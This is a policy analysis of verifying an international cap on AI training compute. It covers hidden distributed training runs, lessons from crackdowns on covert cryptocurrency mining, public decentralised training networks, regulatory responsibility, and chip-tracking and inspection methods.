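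New methods could instead reduce the number of chips needed. *MuLoCo* changes the rule each DiLoCo node uses to adjust its parameters, which makes updates more consistent across nodes. It trained better models than DiLoCo at several sizes. If that advantage holds in large networks, the 10^26 run would need fewer than 75,000 chips. The Chinchilla formula adds uncertainty in both directions, because it was fitted to models of no more than 280 billion parameters and 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

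Two other simplifications favour the developer. The simulation assumes an unlimited supply of good training text, but even the 10^25 run would process nearly twice the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer with less text would have to repeat some of it, and each repetition helps less. The simulation also assumes that every node finishes on time. At the hardware failure rate Meta had with Llama 3, a 544-chip network would have a failure every four days, and a 75,000-chip network would have one every 40 minutes.

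Rahman doesn't expect failures to stop a run, since the network doesn't have to wait for late nodes. Repairs may matter more to inspectors than to the training, because someone has to visit the site. The simulation assumes that nobody discovers the network, through such visits or any other way, and estimates what a hidden run would cost and how good the model would be.

### A limit on memory

The original treaty measures clusters only by computing speed, so nodes with a lot of memory have an advantage. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much. They can hold a model of about 240 billion parameters, close to the ideal size for 10^25 FLOP.

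MIRI therefore proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. Sixteen H100s have that much. This limit would reduce the largest model that fits on an unregistered node to about 91 billion parameters. A developer could train a model of that size for longer and accept lower quality, or split a larger model among several nodes and lose efficiency at each boundary.

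For a model of equal quality, Rahman estimates that the limit would require about five times as many nodes and raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly 50%. The cost would rise less than the number of nodes because each node would be smaller. Only 16 A100s fit within 1,280 gigabytes, so five new nodes would contain 80 chips, 60% more than the 50 in the one node they would replace. MIRI's earlier blog post says the limit would nearly double the cost of frontier-scale runs. That is compatible with Rahman's lower estimate at 10^25 FLOP because larger runs work best with larger models. At 10^26 FLOP, the ideal size is around 800 billion parameters, almost nine times what a node could hold.

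The limit would place little burden on ordinary users. Research workstations with four to eight chips would stay below it, as would a standard server with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory. But it would also leave some hidden networks unaffected. The cheapest 10^25 networks at 300 and 1,000 megabits per second already use nodes of 16 H100s, which have exactly the permitted amount of memory. Their owners could keep training the weaker models that such nodes can handle.

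More nodes would still give inspectors more places to find and more staff who might talk. MIRI says a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes, but the simulation supports such numbers only for very large runs. The 10^25 network has 34 nodes, and five times as many would be 170.

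## How governments found hidden cryptocurrency mines

Rahman's simulation does not show how often inspectors would find small computing sites scattered among ordinary buildings. The best evidence comes from cryptocurrency mining, because several governments have spent years looking for such sites. Bitcoin miners run machines that guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and the network rewards whoever finds a correct one. Their computing power, called hash rate, is measured in guesses per second. Electricity is their main running cost, so miners go where it is cheap, and some steal it.

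### China

China banned bitcoin mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, was already estimating each country's share of the world's hash rate. It worked with mining pools, which combine the guesses of many miners and divide the rewards among them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes the method as follows:

1. Miners connect to a pool's servers, which record their network addresses.
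2. The pool works out which country each address is in and adds up the hash rate by country.
3. It sends Cambridge these totals but not the addresses.
4. The researchers combine the totals from three or four pools, which have 32% to 38% of the world's hash rate, and assume that the rest has the same distribution.

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the Cambridge estimates from before the ban, and *Bitcoin mining electricity update* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2022) gives the figure for January 2022. The latest estimate comes from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026).

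| Date | China's estimated share of world hash rate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | About 0% |
| September 2021 | More than 20% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% |

When Cambridge published the August figures, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China. The next figures, seven months later, showed that it had not. The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have found or built so much untraceable space within a month. More likely, many had kept running and used virtual private networks to appear to be in another country. Such use of VPNs probably also explains why Germany and Ireland have large shares in the data but no significant mining known to the researchers.

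Many Chinese machines did stop for a while. The whole network's hash rate fell from roughly 194 exahashes (194 × 10^18 guesses) per second before the ban to 57 on 27 June 2021. But a verifier who relied on network addresses that summer would have reported full compliance when it was probably far from complete.

The 2026 estimate uses a different method. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes it as a blend of pool data, machine sales and the software that miners install. China's 12.2% is a smaller share of a much larger network, and comes to 115 exahashes per second, compared with about 40 in January 2022. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, but if Chinese miners' machines average 20 to 25 joules per trillion guesses, they still use 2.3 to 2.9 gigawatts. The 75,000-chip network in Rahman's simulation would draw about 3% of that.

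A very large amount of computing has survived five years of prohibition in China, despite the *state's* power. The Cambridge researchers say that underground miners rely on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. But national shares of mining don't show how many mines Chinese officials found, or whether they missed the rest or chose to leave some alone. Philpot attributes the recent decline partly to enforcement in Xinjiang, which suggests that officials can find more mines when they try.

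### Malaysia

Mining is legal in Malaysia unless it uses stolen electricity. Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025) reports that investigators found 13,827 premises using power illegally to mine bitcoin between 2020 and August 2025. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost RM4.57 billion (more than $1 billion). Police have seized over 75,000 mining machines and arrested 629 people since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) counts 3,049 raids up to May 2026.

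That is about 25 machines per raid. At roughly 3 kilowatts each, they would draw about 75 kilowatts, less than the 100-kilowatt container that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to go unnoticed among millions of similar customers. Malaysian inspectors can find sites this small because the miners steal electricity. When a meter is bypassed, the utility delivers more electricity to the neighbourhood than it bills for, and it can detect the difference by comparing the two amounts.

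Meter readings led police to two shophouses containing 135 mining machines (The Star, *Kuala Langat cops seize 135 crypto-mining rigs over electricity theft suspicions*, 2022). The utility, TNB, is now installing smart meters that report tampering, and it keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspicious premises (Free Malaysia Today, *TNB lost RM4.57bil to illegal bitcoin mining since 2020*, 2025). Landlords also have a reason to watch their tenants, because TNB has claimed hundreds of thousands of ringgit from owners whose rented houses contained mines (Yahya, *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB ratusan ribu*, 2026).

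Other clues come from residents' complaints and police searches of the neighbourhood. In the state of Perlis, police found 259 machines at seven addresses after people complained about disruptions to their power supply (The Sun Daily's *Police bust illegal bitcoin mining, seize RM958,000 in equipment* (2026)). Weeks, Chan and Ismail, in *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid*, describe police flying drones over rows of shops to look for unexpected heat, and carrying handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some residents called about strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the sound of the machines.

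Employees can reveal sites that instruments have not detected. During a 2021 operation in Selangor, police arrested nine men who maintained mining machines, and the men told them about other premises they looked after. In total, there were 30 premises in eight districts, with 2,137 machines (Selangor Journal, 2021). This is the closest parallel to finding one node of a training network and then the others, and police made the link through people who serviced several sites.

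Nobody knows how many mines the authorities have missed. DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) quotes Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, as saying that the $1 billion loss is probably a lower bound because it covers only premises that inspectors found. Detected cases of electricity theft for mining rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, but the increase could reflect more mining, better searching or both.

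### Kazakhstan, Iran and Venezuela

In countries short of electricity, mining can attract attention by straining the grid, and a shortage can also shut down mines that officials have not found. Kazakhstan's share of the world's hash rate rose from 1.4% in September 2019 to 13.2% in January 2022 as miners came for its cheap power. The government later rationed electricity and cracked down on illegal operators. By mid-2026, Philpot estimated the country's hash rate at 15 exahashes per second, about 1.6% of the world total.

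Iran used heavily subsidised power to mine bitcoin as a way around sanctions. Its hash rate fell from about 9 exahashes per second to 2 after American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 damaged its energy infrastructure. That decline doesn't measure how well Iranian inspectors find mines. National hash-rate estimates can't distinguish seized machines from idle ones, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

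Venezuela may be a more useful example for treaty verifiers. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that its hash rate rose by about a fifth between March and June. The state runs most of the country's mining, while the police pursue private miners who use the household grid. A government could similarly enforce an AI treaty against its citizens while still training models in its own facilities.

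### The United States

Most American miners have no reason to hide, but the government still struggled to count them. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists 137 mines. The agency knew the capacity of only 101, which together could draw 10,275 megawatts, and knew both the capacity and location of 52. Its staff identified the mines from trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches, and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress.

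The agency's own data showed output rising sharply at five small power plants from 2021, after miners moved in. But the staff needed press articles and company reports to connect the plants to mining, because power records alone would have shown only that electricity use had risen.

The 101 mines average about 100 megawatts, so the list provides little information about small ones. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* explains that small mines often need no local permit and move frequently, while large ones may keep their electricity use secret through private contracts with utilities.

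The agency checked its list against Cambridge's data. If the known mines ran at 80% of capacity, they would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year. Multiplying Cambridge's estimate of world consumption by the American share of mining gives 25 to 91 terawatt-hours, with a central figure of about 46. The known mines' total is above that central figure, but this doesn't show that the list is complete, because the range is so wide and the American share dates from January 2022.

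To get better numbers, the agency obtained emergency approval in January 2024 for a mandatory monthly survey of miners. It already had a general legal power to ask large electricity users about their consumption, but the emergency procedure skipped the usual public comment. Miners sued, and the agency agreed to drop the survey and destroy the answers it had received. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector*, from April 2026, still lists better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government. A regulator that expects to need information about AI chips would do better to complete the ordinary procedure in advance.

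### How training differs from mining

AI developers differ from cryptocurrency miners most in having little reason to steal electricity. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that one operation earned between 25,200 and 31,500 Singapore dollars in a month. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, its 71 machines would use about RM77,000 (around 24,000 Singapore dollars) of electricity in that time, so paying the bill would have taken most of the revenue. An H100 chip costs about $30,000 and uses less than $900 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A developer who can afford the chips can easily pay for the power, and the utility's delivered and billed totals will then match.

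AI training sites also produce heat and noise, but these are less suspicious at a business with an ordinary electricity contract and proper cooling. Malaysian police were looking for heat in abandoned houses and empty shops, whereas a developer can rent a building where people expect air conditioning. Overloaded wiring is also less likely if the utility has agreed to supply the load.

Bitcoin mining also leaves a public record that a private training run would not. Miners' successful guesses go into a public ledger, and their rate shows how much computing power the whole network has. Cambridge could therefore divide a known total among countries, and the surge in September 2021 showed that something was wrong with the earlier figures. Some public AI training networks reward participants in a similar way, but a private developer has no need for a ledger. Verifiers would have to work from chip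 production records, which show how many chips exist but not how many are training a secret model.

Network traffic is more useful for finding a training run than for finding a mine. Training nodes have to exchange updates, so the traffic of one known node may lead inspectors to a shared server or to other nodes. Mining machines work independently and exchange only short messages with a pool, so a mine needs very little bandwidth. Inspectors would have little chance of tracing one mine from another, because two mines with the same owner never have to contact each other and thousands of unrelated miners use the same pools.

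Inspectors who enter a suspected mine, however, usually know at once whether they have found one, because most bitcoin machines can only mine and a bypassed meter is evidence of a crime. A room of 16 H100s might be running a chatbot, analysing medical images or training a small model legally, so inspectors still have to establish what the chips are doing and link that work to a larger run.

### What the mining cases imply about detection rates

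Malaysia's figures allow two rough estimates of how well its searches work. Philpot puts mining in Malaysia at about 6 exahashes per second. If a typical machine there makes 50 to 100 trillion guesses per second, that takes 60,000 to 120,000 machines. The authorities seized about 17,000 a year, or 14% to 29% of the total. The share of illegal machines seized would be higher if many of the rest belong to legal mines, and lower if many illegal miners hide their location from the mining pools.

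Losses average RM330,000 per premises. At the price assumed above, 25 machines would use about RM900 of electricity a day, so the average mine would have run for about a year before inspectors found it. Individual cases vary widely. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that the Johor machines ran for about a month. In Perlis, 259 machines would have taken more than four years to use the RM15.55 million of electricity that the utility lost, though the loss estimate may include electricity used by machines that had already gone. The average excludes mines that nobody has found, so the typical lifetime is probably longer than a year.

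A site that goes undetected for a year could complete a 100-day training run, but not a 740-day one. But a verifier should treat the Malaysian rates as an upper limit for sites that pay for their power. A node of 16 H100s also draws only as much power as five mining machines, a fifth of the number found in the average raid.

Even a much lower detection rate might be useful against a long training run spread across many sites. If inspectors had an independent 1% chance of finding each node in a year, they would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one node in a 34-node network within two years. The mining cases don't show that 1% is realistic for nodes with legitimate electricity contracts, but they suggest that any search should use tips from employees and neighbours, which led police to sites in both Selangor and Perlis.

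### What happens after a raid

Malaysian police made roughly one arrest for every five raids. The deputy home minister gave the raid and arrest figures when asked why prosecutions were so rare. The three men arrested in Johor were a manager and two technicians. Police have crushed seized machines with a steamroller in front of reporters, but miners can often replace them cheaply. The 2,137 machines from Selangor were worth about RM600 each. At that price, the Johor operation would have earned back the cost of its machines in about two weeks. It would have taken three months at RM3,700 per machine, the value of the equipment in Perlis.

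Mining therefore tends to return. The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026) reports that police broke up two operations in the town of Seri Iskandar in July 2026 and seized 62 machines. Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar* describes the seizure of another 48 there in November.

Seizing AI chips would hurt their owner far more than seizing mining machines hurts a miner. Sixteen H100s cost about $480,000, more than a hundred times as much as 25 mining machines at the Selangor price. A treaty could also make the chips difficult to replace. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Each seizure would then permanently reduce the hidden stock, whereas Malaysian miners can buy more machines.

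A single raid may achieve less against a training run than against a mine. Unplugging a mining machine ends its output, but if each of 34 nodes holds a full copy of a model, removing one leaves 33 copies and about 97% of the chips. The raid may also alert the operators that inspectors are looking for them. Police who find one node might therefore do better to watch it and question its suppliers before entering, although training could continue in the meantime. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how governments should respond to a violation, and the mining campaigns give little guidance, because Malaysian police can charge each miner with theft without proving a connection to any other site.

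## Public training networks that anyone can watch

The people behind the best-known distributed training runs advertise them. Covenant AI released an early version of Covenant-72B in *Checkpoint-One*, partway through training, and anyone could follow the run on Templar, the permissionless network that trained the model. Runs like this are among the easiest to notice because they are publicized, so they are a poor guide to how many private runs exist.

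### Why strangers need public records

Templar ran on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). Bittensor hosts projects called subnets and pays contributors in tokens, which they can sell. To contribute, someone with spare chips needs to find a subnet, install its software and learn which part of the training text to work on, so the organisers have to publish all of this.

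The organisers also can't trust people they have never met. A participant might copy someone else's update, or send in useless numbers, to collect the reward. Lidin and colleagues describe Gauntlet, the system that guards against this in each round of training:

1. Each participant trains on an assigned share of the text and uploads an update to online storage. Every other participant can see its location.
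2. A validator, which checks the others' work, tests some of the updates by measuring how much each one reduces the model's error on a small sample of text.
3. The validator compares the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the participant may have copied it and gets a negative score.
4. The validator selects the best updates and announces which ones the participants should average.

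The scores affect what participants earn, so participants have good reason to want the scores made public. Even with such checks, a public network can fail. The company Macrocosmos opened its Bittensor network, IOTA, to strangers in June 2025, and overload and deliberate attacks brought it down almost immediately, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

Other developers publish their runs in different ways. The startup Nous Research coordinates its Psyche network through programs on another blockchain, Solana, and displays the runs on a public dashboard (Nous Research, *The Next Phase of Psyche*). Pluralis also has a dashboard. Prime Intellect approved the participants in INTELLECT-1 beforehand, so it had less need for public scores, but it still published the model and a detailed technical report.

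### What an observer can work out

For Covenant-72B, the public information answers some of an inspector's questions and leaves others open:

| Question | What anyone can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | At least 70 participant IDs, about 24 of them active at a time | Legal names, and whether one person held several IDs |
| Where were the chips? | Where each participant stored updates | The building, and perhaps even the country |
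| How large was the run? | Parameters, training tokens and time per round | The exact hardware at each site |
| How good is the model? | Test scores, and copies of the model to download | Who uses it, and for what |

Payments may help identify participants. If a participant sells tokens through an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a court could order the exchange to identify the seller. The hardware requirement also narrows the search, because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, the generation after the H100. Cruz estimates that renting eight cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, or $36,000 a month. Few hobbyists would pay that much, and anyone who rented the chips left a billing record with a cloud company.

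An observer can also estimate the network's speed. In an average round, 16.9 participants contributed updates, each after 30 steps on 192 passages of 2,048 tokens. Together they processed about 199 million tokens, which takes 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. A round lasted 1,270 seconds, so the rate was

8.6 × 10^19 ÷ 1,270 ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At that rate, the whole run would take about 80 days and cost roughly $1.6 million at Cruz's rental price.

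In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a much higher figure for Templar, 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is about 300 times less than the largest data centres. This figure is close to the combined theoretical 8-bit speed of 24 participants' chips, so it may reflect the hardware's capacity rather than the run's actual speed. By the lower figure, Templar was more than 4,000 times slower than the largest data centres.

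About 230 H100s running at 30% of their 16-bit speed could match the lower rate and would draw around a quarter of a megawatt. A company that did the same work in secret would therefore be hard to find through its electricity use or chip purchases. Covenant-72B was easy to notice only because its developers wanted people to know about it.

Public records also stop when the public training run ends. Covenant AI released the model under a licence that lets anyone modify it, and a copy of its description already appears under another account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If someone downloads the model and trains it further in private, no ledger will record that training.

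### The largest runs by late 2026

Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, decentralised training would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that the growth would last, mainly because the networks would struggle to gather enough chips. It estimated from the size of Folding@home and the Bitcoin network that decentralised training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger.

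The largest public runs since 2024 suggest that growth slowed in 2026:

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training compute | Open to strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | No |
| Consilience (Psyche) | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | No |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | Published March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |
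| Orion-100B (IOTA) | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | No |
| Teutonic-I (Bittensor) | June to August 2026 | 8.6 billion | Unknown | Yes |

Orion-100B has the most parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days to save money. The run used less than 1/700 of the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

Teutonic-I's training compute is unknown even though the project was public. Participants competed by training the current best model further and submitting the result, which replaced that model if it predicted text measurably better. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 of these contests, of which the submitted model won 203. The final model has about an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B but averaged 62% on 11 tests, against Covenant-72B's 58%.

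Teutonic-I's organisers let participants choose their own data, hardware and training time, so an observer can't multiply parameters by tokens to estimate the computation. Participants also have a reason to keep their methods secret, because the reigning champion earns all the rewards. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that similar winner-takes-all rewards in an earlier Bittensor contest led people to hoard models. Teutonic-I was a series of separate runs, each of which was distributed only if the participant split the work across sites.

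*Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* (greyAll) reports that a successor with about 110 billion parameters had not begun training in August. Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-3 model centrally. By October 2026 it was selling training, inference and computing power, and had released a new version of its coding agent, described in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026). It is harder to tell how active Psyche and Pluralis still are. Even the Decentralization Research Center, which looks for alternatives to concentrated AI, concluded in October 2026 that frontier-scale training remains concentrated.

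These models give regulators little reason for immediate alarm. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is perhaps a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

### Who counts as the developer

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, and about a two-hundredth of California's threshold. If public runs again grew 20-fold a year, they would pass the EU threshold in about a year and California's in less than two.

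Some EU duties apply to smaller models, however. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a language model is "general-purpose", and Covenant-72B used more than that. The provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if anyone can download the model for free.

The AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium that develops a model is usually the provider. Covenant AI fits that description much better than the participants in the Covenant-72B run, who supplied computing power and followed the company's instructions.

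California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model or initiates its training. Covenant AI would clearly be covered if it organised a run above the threshold. Read literally, the law might also cover every participant, though most would probably have too little revenue to be fined.

Teutonic-I is a harder case because 203 successive winners changed the model. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Each winner could stay below that limit even if their combined compute far exceeded it. The organisers are the obvious people to hold responsible. The model's page names four authors, including Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, but they could argue that they only ran a contest and did not train the model. If hundreds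 of anonymous people trained a model without an organiser, a regulator might have nobody to pursue except whoever published it.

### Who could be ordered to stop

A government that knows about a training run still has to find someone who can stop it. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully peer-to-peer network might have no one obvious to hold accountable and no obvious place to intervene, which people in the field call the "no off-switch" problem. When they wrote in 2025, no training network was fully decentralised.

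The team that trained Covenant-72B had enough control over the run that it could presumably have ended it. Lidin and colleagues report that they extended the training schedule partway through because fewer participants had contributed than planned, and later made each combined update smaller when progress slowed. A government could also have ordered Cloudflare to block the storage that held the updates, although participants might have switched to another storage provider.

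Identifiable companies are also behind the other networks. Nous Research chooses what to train on Psyche, and a second company helps develop it, according to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*. Macrocosmos runs IOTA, and Prime Intellect and Pluralis organised their own runs.

Events at Bittensor in April 2026 suggest how much an order against one company might achieve. Covenant AI left the network on 9 April. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Steeves of secretly keeping control of the network and suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments but did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person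 group that manages network upgrades.

If Dare is right, a government could order one named person to cut off a run's funding. If Steeves is right, it would probably need to compel the three people who manage upgrades, and they might live in different countries.

TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reports that Steeves launched Teutonic on the same subnet four days after Covenant AI left. OpenAgents' *OAPN #3* reports that some of Templar's former contributors joined another project. An order against Covenant AI might therefore have ended its run but left the payment system and many of the people available for the next one.

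Organisers may also become less important. Steeves predicted that Covenant AI's departure would lead to the first "headless" subnets on Bittensor, and proposed letting token holders transfer their support to another team. In June, Steeves set up a 3-billion-parameter run on 128 strangers' machines in five minutes. It cost about 5 TAO, Bittensor's token (TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*), or about $1,300 at mid-April prices. The model is small, but if one person can start a run so quickly, shutting down a run's organiser may achieve little.

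For now, companies probably remain in charge. Nous Research staff announced which models the Psyche network would train next, even though the company says that Psyche's programs coordinate training with "no human intermediary". Somebody also has to design each model and fix the software when it fails, and larger runs will probably need more of this work.

### The same software among invited members

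Low-communication training works just as well in private. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience admitted only approved participants, and Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* describes screening Psyche's first providers of computing power before opening the network. Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres, rented from several providers for around $60 an hour in total. If the company had not published the results, outsiders would probably never have heard of the run.

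Members of an invitation-only run who trusted one another would not need a recruitment page, public scores or token payments. They could keep their updates in private storage and never release the model. An observer could then learn none of the items in the "What anyone can find out" column for Covenant-72B. Inspectors would have to rely on chip purchases, electricity use, cloud bills and the storage company's records, or on a member willing to talk.

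A private group would also have more trouble replacing participants who left. Covenant AI set Templar's rewards so that there were usually a few more active participants than places, and newcomers could quickly fill a gap. A private group would have to approach each replacement, and anyone who declined would know about the run.

Inspectors might learn of some private runs from the companies that provide the software. Macrocosmos offers on its *IOTA* page to run customers' own training jobs, so it should know who those customers are, much as a cloud provider does. But it would have no record of a group that ran open-source training software on its own chips.

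## Verifying an international limit on computing power

A government that wanted to break a treaty could run open-source training software on its own chips, with staff sworn to secrecy. Other governments would have to detect the run without subpoenas. Two proposals for a limit led by the United States and China show how they might try. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would set a 16-chip limit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the other proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. It would let AI development continue in data centres that auditors from both countries could inspect, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a contributor.

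Both proposals depend on knowing where nearly all AI chips are. Distributed training makes gaps in that knowledge more dangerous, because missing chips no longer have to be in one place to be useful.

### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks:

- keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules
- keeping new chips from escaping monitoring
- finding existing chips that someone has hidden

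For monitored chips, Koopmanschap and Barten would combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this approach to work at any threshold because it covers every chip individually. Distributed training makes verification harder because a job that is legal at one site may be part of an illegal run. Inspectors would have to add up jobs across sites or stop the sites from exchanging updates.

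New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Splitting a training run doesn't help a developer avoid these controls, because a split run needs at least as many chips. But Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too, now that Huawei supplies much of China's new computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

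They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. Inspectors begin the other two tasks with chips or factories they already know about, but they have no such starting point when searching for hidden chips. Smaller sites are also harder to find because they employ fewer people, leave fewer records and resemble more of the buildings around them. Satellites may already miss sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

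Better training methods lower the threshold over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, gives the example of a model that would have taken 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 but only about 1,000 in 2024. Low-communication training creates a similar problem for inspectors even if the computation stays the same, because a very large run can use sites too small for satellites to find reliably. Detection could therefore fail even under a generous limit.

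Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban training above 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP but include no method of looking for hidden chips.

### Tracking chips instead of data centres

Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips. In their example, a training run needs 100,000 H100s, split among twenty data centres with 5,000 each. Each site draws about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data centre. The power needed is also falling, because each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. After two years, a site with the same computing power would draw 2.3 megawatts.

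They add that a state could easily afford the split if it made the run 30% more expensive, but they assume that figure rather than estimate it. Epoch AI's extrapolated trend suggests that splitting the run across twenty sites would take about 80% more computation. At $30,000 a chip, the extra hardware would cost $2.4 billion instead of $0.9 billion, which a determined government could probably still afford.

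Inspecting data centres would also mean visiting many that have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, non-AI work used more than 80% of data centres' electricity, and some centres housed classified government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the chips. They would still monitor data-centre construction, but Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable against a state trying to evade the limit.

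A chip registry records each chip's owner and location. Inspectors can check it by visiting sites, counting the chips and installing cameras. The chip can also help prove where it is:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long this took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away.
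4. Servers in other places repeat the test to narrow down the location.

A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away but never closer. The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who extracts it can have another device respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think most existing chips need better protection against this. They estimate that adding a secure processor to existing servers would take one to three years, and that replacing enough of the world's chips with more secure ones would take two to five.

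Random checks could make a registry effective against distributed runs. Suppose the registry lists a million chips and a state has moved 544 of them to secret sites. That is enough chips for Rahman's simulated 10^25 FLOP run. Inspectors who ask to see 5,500 chips chosen at random have a 95% chance of asking for at least one that is missing, whether the missing chips are in one building or 34. If only 40 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 72,000 to have the same chance.

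These odds assume that nobody can show inspectors the same chip twice or copy its identity. The registry must also record when a chip breaks, or a state could claim that every missing chip had broken. Inspectors can't tell that a chip is missing if it was never registered, so they would have to compare the registry with factory and sales records from before the treaty. Even a correct registry doesn't show what the chips are used for.

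### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six approaches that could each verify compliance largely independently of the others. They call these approaches layers because one may catch a violation that another misses.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Must inspectors know where the site is? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which jobs a chip has run, from records it signs | Yes, unless chips stop working without a licence |
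| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared jobs | Yes |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared jobs account for all the chips' work | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff choose to report | No |
| Interviews with staff | Violations that staff reveal by accident | No |
| National intelligence | Violations found through informants, hacking or intercepted messages | No |

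The three technical layers deal with hidden sites by keeping chips from reaching them. Inspectors would track chips from the factory until their destruction, or manufacturers would build chips and servers that need regular permission to run. Neither method depends on recognising a building from outside. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and searches of suspicious sites only as supplements, partly because developers can spread a run over many small sites. They expect chip tracking and whistleblowers to remain more effective.

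The technical layers are far from ready. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of high-performance chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors can work with existing chips, but sensors are imprecise, and taps are useless if inspectors can't decrypt the data. The staff-based layers could start soonest, though a small and loyal team might keep its work secret.

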